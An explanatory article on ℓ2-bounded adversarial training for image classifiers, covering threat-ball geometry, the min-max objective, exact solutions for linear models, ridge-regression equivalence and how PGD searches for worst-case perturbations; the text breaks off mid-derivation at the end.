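# Adversarial training with ℓ2-bounded perturbations: what it optimises and how far its robustness reaches

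## What is an ℓ2-bounded perturbation, and what is adversarial training?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to stay correct when someone slightly alters an input to cause a mistake. During training, a search procedure looks close to each training example for an altered version that the model gets badly wrong, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to do better on that version. To measure closeness, researchers mostly use either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change. An ℓ2-bounded perturbation is a change whose Euclidean length stays within a preset limit.

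Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1. It returns a score for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters, and a neural network may have millions of them. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is near zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward zero. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the training images.

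An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 length, that would give an image a wrong label of their choosing, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. In one experiment, a small network correctly classified all of its training images from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, which shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

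Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the number of inputs. Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Their argument uses the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel. A similar argument works for the ℓ2 norm, which limits the total length of the perturbation. If that limit is ε, the attacker can shift each pixel by ε/√n and move the score by εm√n. This grows more slowly with n, but for an image with 150,000 values, √n is still about 387.

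### The ball and its radius

Write the perturbation as δ, with one entry for each of the d coordinates of the input. Its ℓ2 norm is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).

The threat ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, and the attacker may choose any of them. Under the ℓ∞ norm the corresponding set is a cube, because each coordinate may change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 ball instead limits the sum of the squared changes to ε², so the attacker can make small changes to many coordinates or a large change to one.

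Common ℓ2 radii are ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and ε = 3 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. For CIFAR-10, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed ε = 0.5 for the public ℓ2 leaderboard in *RobustBench* and 8/255 for the ℓ∞ leaderboard. Both leaderboard values remain standard, and Bunzel (2026) used them in *VanillaBench* to compare 186 robust models, of which only 20 belong to the ℓ2 track. For ImageNet, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained models at nine ℓ2 radii from 0.01 to 5 and described those at 3 as highly robust.

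An ℓ2 budget such as 0.5 is hard to picture on its own. Dividing it by √d gives the root-mean-square change per coordinate when the attacker uses the whole budget, and multiplying the result by 255 converts it to the brightness steps of an 8-bit image.

| Dataset | Coordinates d | √d | Radius ε | ε/√d | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.5 | 0.0090 | 2.3 |
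| ImageNet | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 388.0 | 3 | 0.0077 | 2.0 |

Spread evenly over the image, both budgets allow a change of about two brightness steps out of 255 per coordinate, which a person would hardly notice. The attacker can also concentrate the change on k coordinates and move each by ε/√k. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, this is enough to move a single colour value by 0.5, half its full range, or all three colours of one pixel by 0.29 each (about 74 steps). On ImageNet at ε = 3, the attacker can turn three black pixels white, since that changes nine coordinates by 1 and √9 = 3.

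On CIFAR-10, neither the usual ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 nor the usual ℓ∞ cube at 8/255 contains the other. The ball reaches 0.5 along any one coordinate, while the cube reaches only 8/255, or about 0.03. But a corner of the cube lies 8/255 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74 from the centre, more than three times the radius of the ball. A model that is robust throughout the cube therefore need not be robust throughout the ball. Bunzel calls ℓ2 at 0.5 a weaker threat than ℓ∞ at 8/255, which is fair as a statement about the average change per coordinate (2.3 steps against 8).

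### The training loop

Adversarial training adds an attack step to ordinary training. The program draws a batch of labelled images and attacks each one while keeping the model's parameters fixed. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps that raise the loss and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step would leave it. The program then computes the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels, and updates the parameters to lower it. It repeats the attack for each new batch because perturbations that caused errors before an update may not cause them afterwards.

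Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training, because each attack step needs about as much work as an ordinary update. Salman and colleagues used three attack steps, so each update took roughly four times as long as an ordinary one.

Keeping the original label also assumes that the ball is too small for any perturbation within it to change an image's true class, for example from cat to dog.

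### A short history

Szegedy and colleagues already trained on adversarial examples in 2013, aiming for better accuracy on ordinary images. They mixed a continually refreshed pool of these examples into the MNIST training set and reduced a small network's test error to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a conventional penalty on large weights. They saw a gain only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers, and their search for adversarial examples was too slow for wide use.

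A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found a way to do this with less computation. Their fast gradient sign method, a one-step ℓ∞ attack, computes the gradient of the loss once and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They trained on a loss that gave equal weight to the clean and attacked versions of each image. On MNIST at ε = 0.25 (ℓ∞), this reduced the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Random noise of the same maximum size was evidently a poor substitute for the attack in training, since control networks trained on it still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked images, depending on the kind of noise.

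The 17.9% figure, however, was measured against the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Robustness to that attack may not extend to stronger ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large ε had no robustness to multi-step PGD. They recast the problem as robust optimisation, a tradition they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald, and chose the parameters that minimise the highest loss any allowed perturbation can reach. Two groups had written down versions of this min-max problem in 2015, but with one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead, and their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

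The group trained those models only against ℓ∞ attacks, then tested them against ℓ2 attacks. The MNIST model seemed to do well, with good accuracy even at an ℓ2 radius of 4.5, but *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) evaluated the same model at a radius of 3 and found that its accuracy kept falling as the attack ran for more iterations.

Training on ℓ2 attacks came later and stayed uncommon for some time. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* counts only one earlier paper with ℓ2-trained models, which is an undercount, because *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes adversarial training with an ℓ2 attack on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attacks on the resulting MNIST model needed much larger changes to succeed, and some of the altered digits looked like a different digit, which is roughly what one would hope for from a robust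 model.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and Rice (2020) later found that one-step training was about as effective as PGD training if the step started from a random point, again under the ℓ∞ norm. They reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after six minutes of training, compared with ten hours for an earlier fast method.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. No one can compute this exactly for a large network, and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. Certificates,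 which are proofs that no input within a given distance changes the prediction, give a lower bound that is often far below the true value. A robust accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the norm, the radius and the attack used.

MadryLab, the research group behind the 2017 formulation, distributes a set of models that illustrates both measures. All are ResNet-50s, a standard image network, and the attack is PGD with 100 steps. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 95.25% and a robust accuracy of 0.14% at ℓ2 radius 0.5. With adversarial training at that radius, clean accuracy is 90.83% and robust accuracy is 70.11%. The adversarially trained model's robust accuracy falls at larger radii, to 40.22% at ε = 1 and 4.97% at ε = 2. On ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 3, adversarial training raises robust accuracy from 0.12% to 35.09% and lowers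 clean accuracy from 76.13% to 57.90%.

The loss of clean accuracy grows with the training radius. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell from 75.80% without adversarial training to 73.16% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, 62.83% at 3 and 56.13% at 5. Their accuracy at radius 3 is five points higher than MadryLab's for the same architecture, so the training recipe also affects accuracy. However, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that ℓ2 adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they used the full dataset.

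### Why use a norm ball?

Scoring a model on an arbitrary image requires the correct label, and paying people to label every image an attacker might produce is slow and expensive. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that we can avoid this by taking an image with a known label and assuming that every image inside a norm ball around it has the same label. On this view, the radius should be as large as it can be without changing the true class, whether or not a person can see the change.

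By that standard, the ℓ2 norm has a weakness, which Goodfellow demonstrates on MNIST. He compares a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance. Uniform noise of up to 0.3 per pixel has an ℓ2 length of 4.8, yet a 4 with this noise added is still clearly a 4. A ball around the 4 large enough to include the noise would therefore extend well past the distance at which a 4 can become a 9. This happens because an ℓ2 perturbation can concentrate its change on the few pixels needed to draw or erase a stroke. The ℓ∞ norm prevents this, but it doesn't measure visible change faithfully either. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, produced MNIST images with large ℓ∞ changes and very little visible distortion.

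A norm ball also excludes many changes that a person would consider trivial. Tsipras and colleagues list rotations, translations and smooth spatial deformations, and Croce and colleagues add changes of colour. Lighting changes are another example. Adding 10/255 to every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image leaves it looking almost the same, but the perturbation has length 10/255 × 55.4 ≈ 2.2. This is more than four times the standard radius, so robustness at ε = 0.5 guarantees nothing about the brightened image. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations as "necessary but not sufficient".

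Real attackers have no reason to stay within the ball. Goodfellow calls the norm-ball setting a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but does not model a practical security problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing scenario in which an attacker would be bound by them. The ℓ2 ball rarely meets that standard. The better reason to study it is that it defines a simple requirement exactly, and standard networks fail that requirement almost completely.

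## What does the min-max objective reward?

Adversarial training tries to lower the robust loss, which is the highest loss anywhere in the threat ball, averaged over examples. For ℓ2 perturbations, the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues takes this average over all the data a model might meet:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

As before, δ is the perturbation of the input x, and ε is the radius. The new symbols are θ for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss. E is the average over D, the distribution of labelled inputs. In the inner maximisation, the attacker searches for the worst perturbation, and the outer minimisation trains the model.

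Nobody can compute an average over D, because nobody has all the data. Training uses the n labelled examples at hand:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

A low robust loss limits the share of examples that have an error somewhere in their ball. With cross-entropy, a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the model gives the correct label a probability above one half, and so predicts it. Any example with an error in its ball therefore has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2, and the share of such examples cannot exceed the robust loss divided by ln 2. If the robust loss is 0.1, at most about 14% of the examples can have such errors. A robust loss below (ln 2)/n rules them out for all n examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this threshold is about 0.000014. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues,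 2019) uses the same condition for linear classifiers. These bounds require the true maximum loss in each ball, which an attack may fail to find.

The guarantee also covers only the examples in the average. The training-set objective depends only on the model's outputs inside n balls, one around each training point. Two models that agree inside those balls get the same value, even if one of them is wrong on every other image. If a new image lies 0.2 from a training image of the same class, and the model makes no errors within 0.5 of that training image, the model is robust around the new image up to at least 0.3. A new image more than 0.5 from every training image has no such guarantee, so any robustness there has to come from how the network and training algorithm generalise.

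### An attacker who moves the data

The same objective also describes an attacker who moves the whole data distribution. Suppose the attacker can move each input by at most ε, without changing its label, and wants to make the average loss on the moved data as high as possible. Each point can be moved independently of the others, so the attacker does best by moving each one to the position in its ε-ball where its loss is highest. The resulting average is the robust loss. Adversarial training is therefore ordinary training on the worst distribution this attacker can produce. The attacker cannot change how common each class is, or move one image further than ε by leaving another in place.

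Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, study a looser threat. Their attacker may choose any distribution but incurs a penalty of λ times its squared Wasserstein distance from the training data. The squared Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance the data would have to move to produce that distribution. The problem again splits into one search per point, for the position z that maximises L(θ, z, y) − λ‖z − x‖². At the best position, the slope of the loss equals 2λ times the distance moved. The attacker therefore moves a point far if the loss is steep there and hardly at all if it is flat. A linear classifier's loss is almost flat around a confidently classified example, so the example stays nearly where it was, whereas under the fixed limit it would move the full distance ε.

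A large λ makes this search easy, because the penalised loss then has a single peak, but it also keeps the perturbed points close to the original data. With a smaller λ, climbing the loss separately from each point can be inefficient, since swapping two points' destinations may lower the total distance penalty. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that no such swap can lower the penalty of an optimal attack. The standard ℓ2 objective has no such condition because it does not penalise movement inside the ball.

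### The exact solution for a linear classifier

For a deep network, nobody can write down the worst perturbation. For a linear classifier it takes one line. Let the model predict +1 when w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative, with labels y = ±1. The signed score y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss falls as it rises. A perturbation δ changes it by y(w·δ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so the attacker can lower the signed score by at most ε‖w‖. The perturbation

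δ = −yε w/‖w‖

achieves this. It uses the whole budget and heads straight for the decision boundary. With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the robust loss of one example is

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖)).

Charles and colleagues show that this function, like the ordinary logistic loss, is convex in w, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

For w = (3, 4), with ‖w‖ = 5, and x = (1, 0.5) with label +1, the score is 3 + 2 = 5 and the loss is 0.0067. At ε = 0.5, the worst perturbation is −0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.3, −0.4), which moves the input to (0.7, 0.1). The score drops to 2.5 and the loss rises to 0.079, nearly twelve times as high. A perturbation of the same length at a right angle to w, such as (0.4, −0.3), leaves the score at 5.

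The distance from x to the decision boundary is y(w·x)/‖w‖, which is 1 in this example, so the signed score after the attack is ‖w‖ × (distance − ε). Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, interpret this as moving every example towards the boundary by ε and then training as usual. Weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, leaves the examples in place and adds a multiple of ‖w‖ or its square to the loss.

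The shift favours large weights if the example is still on the correct side of the boundary afterwards, and small weights if it is not. Doubling w does not move the boundary. The table gives the robust loss of the same example at two radii.

| Radius ε | w = (3, 4) | w = (6, 8) | w = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.0067 | 0.693 |
| 1.5 | 2.58 | 5.01 | 0.693 |

At ε = 0.5 the attacker cannot reach the decision boundary, so larger weights lower the loss. At ε = 1.5 the attacker can always cross it, so larger weights raise the loss, and weights of zero give the lowest loss of the three choices.

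Goodfellow and colleagues saw an advantage in having the term ε‖w‖ (in their ℓ∞ version, ε times the sum of the absolute weights) inside the loss, where its effect fades once the model is confident enough. Galloway and colleagues reply that this happens only if the model can be confident and correct after the shift, which requires a small ε. They expect larger radii to make training unstable, and they prefer weight decay. Their main experiment used ℓ∞ attacks. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, using one-step attacks at ε = 0.25. It reached about 96% accuracy on clean images and 71% under the same attack, but an attacker could reduce its accuracy to chance by setting a few well-chosen pixels. This is good evidence against judging a model by a single norm, but it does not test ℓ2 training.

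### Separable data and the largest margin

Suppose some linear classifier gets every training example right. The margin of such a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the closest training example, and the max-margin classifier, also known as the support vector machine, has the largest margin, γ. The max-margin classifier is correct throughout the ball of radius ε around every training example if ε is below γ, but no linear classifier can achieve this if ε is above γ.

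*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the type of solution changes when the perturbation size ε passes the maximum margin γ. With the paper's loss, e^(−y(w·x)), the attack multiplies the loss of every example by e^(ε‖w‖). As the weights grow in the max-margin direction, the ordinary loss shrinks like e^(−γ‖w‖), so the robust loss shrinks like e^(−(γ−ε)‖w‖). When ε is below γ, the robust loss approaches zero without reaching it, and the weights grow for as long as training continues. When ε is above γ, large weights increase the robust loss, and a finite solution exists. Ordinary training with a penalty λ‖w‖ added to the loss would give the same solution for some λ. For a training set of two mirror-image examples, that solution is w = 0.

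This equivalence weakens the contrast that Galloway and colleagues draw. In the linear ℓ2 case, too large a radius makes the weights too small, just as too much weight decay would.

Li and colleagues prove that when ε is below γ, ℓ2 adversarial training on separable data converges in direction to the max-margin classifier. Plain gradient descent converges to the same direction. The attack subtracts the same ε from every example's distance to the decision boundary, so the classifier that maximises the smallest distance before the attack also maximises it afterwards. Under ℓ∞ and other norms, adversarial and plain training generally converge to different directions.

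Adversarial training converges to the max-margin direction much faster than ordinary training. In both, the part of w that points away from that direction stays bounded, so the error in direction shrinks only as fast as ‖w‖ grows. In ordinary training, ‖w‖ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, because the loss and its gradient soon become tiny. An attack with ε just below γ keeps the loss up, so the weights continue to grow quickly. After T steps, the error in direction is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes a number of steps proportional to 1/0.1² = 100 at the first rate and to e^(1/0.1) ≈ 22,000 at the second. However, ε has to be closer to γ for longer planned runs, which requires knowing γ beforehand.

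Charles and colleagues fix the radius and count the steps until the margin is at least ε. Their simplest case is a variant of the perceptron. The ordinary perceptron updates its weights only when it misclassifies an example, while the variant also updates on examples that an attacker could make it misclassify. If no input is longer than 1, the variant stops after at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))² updates, with a margin of at least ε. With γ = 0.5, this is at most 25 updates for ε = 0.25 and 841 for ε = 0.45. The ordinary perceptron stops after at most 1/γ² = 4 updates, but with no guaranteed margin size.

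For logistic regression they prove a similar bound, polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), whereas plain gradient descent can need exponentially many steps. One of their examples has a single training point, (1, 0) with label +1, and starting weights that point the wrong way, such as (0, 5). Plain gradient descent never changes the second weight, so to reach a margin of 0.9 it has to raise the first to 10.3, which takes about 30,000 steps with a step size of 1. Adversarial training at ε = 0.9 also shrinks the second weight, because the attacker exploits it, and reaches the same margin in roughly 150 steps, even with a smaller step size of 0.046.

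They also show that fitting adversarial examples is not enough by itself to reach a large margin quickly. A procedure could collect every adversarial example found so far and then pick any linear classifier that gets them all right. In the worst case, the number of rounds it needs to reach a given margin grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, even with only two training points. High-dimensional space has so many directions that the procedure can keep choosing a small-margin classifier that no earlier attack has ruled out. Gradient descent on the robust loss avoids this problem because each step also moves the weights towards a larger margin.

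On two small datasets, one synthetic and one of iris flowers, Charles and colleagues found that adversarial training quickly reached a margin equal to the perturbation radius ε, after which the margin grew much more slowly. This fits the formula, because once an example is more than ε from the boundary, training can lower its loss by enlarging the weights without moving the boundary.

### Large step sizes

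Proofs of this kind usually limit the step size. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, remove that limit for linear logistic regression, but their theory concerns ℓ∞ attacks. They prove that gradient descent with any constant step size converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin after the worst ℓ∞ attack. Earlier theory required step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of coordinates grows.

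They expect most of their results to carry over to other norms, including ℓ2, but the gain under ℓ2 would be smaller. The upper bounds that Li and colleagues and Charles and colleagues need for ℓ2 depend on the radius and the margin but not on the number of coordinates. The paper's main contrast, between the classifiers produced by adversarial and ordinary training, would also disappear, because the two classifiers have the same direction under ℓ2.

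Two results in the paper are specific to ℓ∞, and Feng and Paudice exclude them from the extension. For any number of steps T, they construct a dataset on which the robust loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. On the same data, the robust loss increases infinitely often, while in ordinary training the loss eventually falls at every step. Both effects come from the ℓ∞ penalty, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which has a kink wherever a single weight crosses zero. Thousands of small weights can jump back and forth across zero and together outweigh the progress on the one weight that matters. The ℓ2 penalty ε‖w‖ has a kink only where all the weights are zero, so this construction does not work for it.

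Their neural-network experiments do include ℓ2 attacks. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness usually climbs to about 2/η and hovers there. In adversarial training it climbed, began to oscillate and then drifted downwards, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Small random changes to the training images did not have this effect, so it does not result simply from the data changing at every step. They computed the curvature with the attacked images held fixed, which leaves out how changing the parameters would change the attack.

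### Least squares and ridge regression

Regression also has an exact worst case, and here ℓ2 attacks change the solution itself. Let a linear model predict a number y as w·x, with residual r = y − w·x. An attacker can shift the prediction by anything from −ε‖w‖ to ε‖w‖, and does most damage by pushing it further from y. The worst squared error is

(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖².

For a linear model with residual r, the worst squared error under perturbations of ℓ2 norm at most ε is (|r| + ε‖w‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖². Ridge regression, the standard way to keep weights small in least squares, minimises r² + λ‖w‖². With λ = ε² it has the first and last terms but not the middle one, which penalises large weights more when the fit is poor. For w = (3, 4), x = (1, 0.5), ε = 0.5 and a target of 6, the residual is 1 and the worst squared error is (1 + 2.5)² = 12.25, while the ridge expression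 gives 1 + 6.25 = 7.25. If the target is 5, the residual is zero and both give 6.25.

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses how this middle term affects training in single-index models, such as linear and logistic regression, where the prediction depends on the input only through one weighted sum w·x. The attacker has to choose only one number s between −1 and 1, rather than d coordinates, because a perturbation affects the prediction only by shifting the weighted sum by sε‖w‖. If the loss is convex in that sum, s = −1 or s = 1 is always a worst case.

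Sabelli further assumes that the inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, that training uses each example once, and that the number of coordinates is very large. The least-squares results assume a single Gaussian centred at zero. Under these assumptions, training follows an almost deterministic path that equations can predict.

For least squares, let E be the root-mean-square prediction error without an attack. Half the worst squared error, averaged over the data, is then

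½E² + κE‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖², with κ = ε√(2/π) ≈ 0.80ε.

The gradient of this expression is that of ridge regression with two settings that change during training. Both depend on the ratio q = ‖w‖/E, which rises as the fit improves relative to the size of the weights. The ridge strength is (ε² + κ/q)/(1 + κq), and the learning rate is 1 + κq times its nominal value. For ε = 0.5:

| q = ‖w‖/E | Effective ridge strength | Effective learning rate |
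|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.2 × nominal |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.8 × nominal |
| 10 | 0.06 | 5.0 × nominal |

A model that fits poorly behaves as if it had strong ridge regularisation, which fades as the error falls. The average update is exactly the same as under ridge regularisation. The random part differs slightly, and Sabelli bounds the effect of this difference by a constant that does not grow with the number of coordinates.

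If q settles at a fixed value, as it does in Sabelli's simulations, training ends at an ordinary ridge solution. Ridge regression shrinks the weights mainly along directions in which the inputs vary little. The ℓ2 attacker has the same budget in every direction, so a weight on a low-variance direction is as exploitable as an equally large weight on any other, but it contributes less to the prediction.

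The best amount of shrinkage depends on the radius ε. Suppose the inputs have unit variance in every direction, the labels have no noise and the learning rate is close to zero. Up to ε = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the true weights also minimise the robust loss, so the model can be as robust as possible without losing accuracy. At ε = 1, the best weights are half the true ones. From ε = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 upwards, they are all zero, so the most robust model ignores its input. Radii this small have such a large effect because the inputs have a standard deviation of only 1 along w, the only direction that affects the prediction. The typical length of an input is much larger, at √d, or about 55 for the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image.

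Sabelli also shows that in adversarial least squares, no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights get closer to the minimiser of the robust loss at every stage. In ordinary least squares without label noise, any small enough constant rate does guarantee this, because the error on every example vanishes at the solution and the updates shrink with it. With adversarial perturbations, the worst-case error never vanishes, so updates on individual examples keep moving the weights even at the minimiser. Close to the minimiser, this random movement outweighs the remaining progress. Label noise has the same effect in ordinary least squares, as Sabelli's formula for the largest safe learning rate confirms, but adversarial training causes it even when the labels are perfect. A learning rate that falls towards zero near the minimiser solves the problem. Sabelli derives the ideal schedule, although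 following it exactly would require knowing the minimiser in advance.

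## How is the worst perturbation found during training?

Since there is no formula for a deep network's worst perturbation, training has to search for one, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) points out that the name is slightly wrong, because the attack increases the loss and is therefore gradient ascent.

### The ℓ2 attack step by step

For an image x with label y, the attack keeps the model's parameters θ fixed and changes only the perturbation δ.

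1. Choose a random starting δ in the ball of radius ε.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input.
3. Move a distance α along it: δ ← δ + α g/‖g‖₂.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε: δ ← δ × min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂).
5. Clip every value of x + δ to between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.
6. Repeat from the second step until K steps are complete.

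Clipping cannot push the image out of the ball, because it only moves coordinates back towards their original values.

The table shows the attack on the linear classifier from the previous section, with w = (3, 4), x = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.5. The exact worst perturbation is (−0.3, −0.4), which gives a loss of 0.079. The attack starts from δ = (−0.2, 0.3) and uses step size α = 0.25. The gradient always points along (−0.6, −0.8), so every step adds (−0.15, −0.20) to δ.

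| Step | δ before projection | Length | δ after projection | Signed score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.20, 0.30) | 0.36 | (−0.20, 0.30) | 5.60 | 0.004 |
| 1 | (−0.35, 0.10) | 0.36 | (−0.35, 0.10) | 4.35 | 0.013 |
| 2 | (−0.50, −0.10) | 0.51 | (−0.49, −0.10) | 3.14 | 0.043 |
| 3 | (−0.64, −0.30) | 0.71 | (−0.45, −0.21) | 2.80 | 0.059 |
| 4 | (−0.60, −0.41) | 0.73 | (−0.41, −0.28) | 2.63 | 0.069 |
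| 5 | (−0.56, −0.48) | 0.74 | (−0.38, −0.32) | 2.56 | 0.074 |

The projection first takes effect at step 2. From then on, the perturbation moves along the edge of the ball towards the exact answer, and the loss rises more slowly.

Dividing the gradient by its length matters because the loss is nearly flat around a confidently classified image. At the starting point in the table, the gradient has length 0.018, so without the division, a step with the same α would move the input by less than 0.005.

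On a real image, the projection usually takes effect on the first step, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so half of all starting points drawn uniformly from the ball lie more than 99.97% of the radius from its centre.

The ℓ∞ version of PGD replaces g/‖g‖₂ with the sign of each entry of g. If the loss were linear, each of these steps would raise it the most for a step of the given size in its own norm. For a gradient of (10, 0.1), the ℓ2 step moves the second coordinate 1% as far as the first, while the sign step moves both equally. The ℓ∞ projection clips each coordinate separately to between −ε and ε, while the ℓ2 projection shrinks the whole perturbation and keeps its direction. Step sizes don't carry over between the two versions, since a sign step of 2/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of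 about 0.43, which is most of the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

*Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) avoids the projection by using the Frank–Wolfe method, which works for any ℓp norm. Under ℓ2, each step finds the point on the edge of the ball in the direction of the gradient g, which is εg/‖g‖₂, and moves δ part of the way towards it. Any point between two points of a ball is also in the ball, so δ stays inside without projection.

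### How many steps, and at what cost

An attack that starts near the edge of the ball may need to cross all of it, so the total length of the K steps, Kα, should be well over ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and 7 steps on CIFAR-10. They ran the attack only once per image in each pass through the data, because the next pass would start from a different random point.

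Published ℓ2 step counts have a similar range. Salman and colleagues used three steps on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) trained MNIST networks with 3 and 40 steps. They measured about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds per pass through the training data, where K is the number of steps. Three steps therefore take about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, and 40 steps about 20 times as long. Each step added about half the time of an ordinary pass, less than the usual rule of thumb, probably because an attack step computes no parameter update.

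Training with 40 steps instead of 3 added little robustness near the training radius. Johnson and Rim set the radius relative to the length of the image, so that ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖x‖₂. They trained at a relative radius of 0.075, which is an absolute radius of about 0.69 for a typical MNIST image of length 9.2. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, robust accuracy at that radius was 96.15% after 3-step training and 96.64% after 40-step training. At twice that radius the gap was wider, with accuracies of 72.53% and 76.03%.

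### Why the search can miss the worst case

Gradient steps find the highest point reliably if the loss is concave in the input, meaning that it has a single hill. The loss of a deep network usually has many. Suppose an attacker can change one number by δ, between −0.5 and 0.5, and a network with two hidden units gives the correct label the signed score

2 − 2.5 max(0, −0.1 − δ) − 4 max(0, δ + 0.1).

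The score is 2 at δ = −0.1. It falls to 1 at the left edge, δ = −0.5, where the prediction is still correct and the loss is 0.31. It falls to −0.4 at the right edge, δ = 0.5, where the prediction is wrong and the loss is 0.91. If PGD starts to the left of −0.1 and takes small steps, it moves to the left edge and stays there. A random start leads to this outcome 40% of the time. With five independent starts, the probability that all of them miss the error drops to about 1%.

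No known method quickly finds the exact worst perturbation for every network. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) for an input t. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the scores are linear in the input, and finding the best perturbation towards one particular wrong label is easy. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which is over a billion for 30 units.

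A cleverer algorithm could skip most combinations, but probably not in every case, because the exact problem is NP-hard. An efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For the ℓ2 ball, a short argument shows this. Take vectors a₁, …, aₙ and let a network compute the wrong label's lead as

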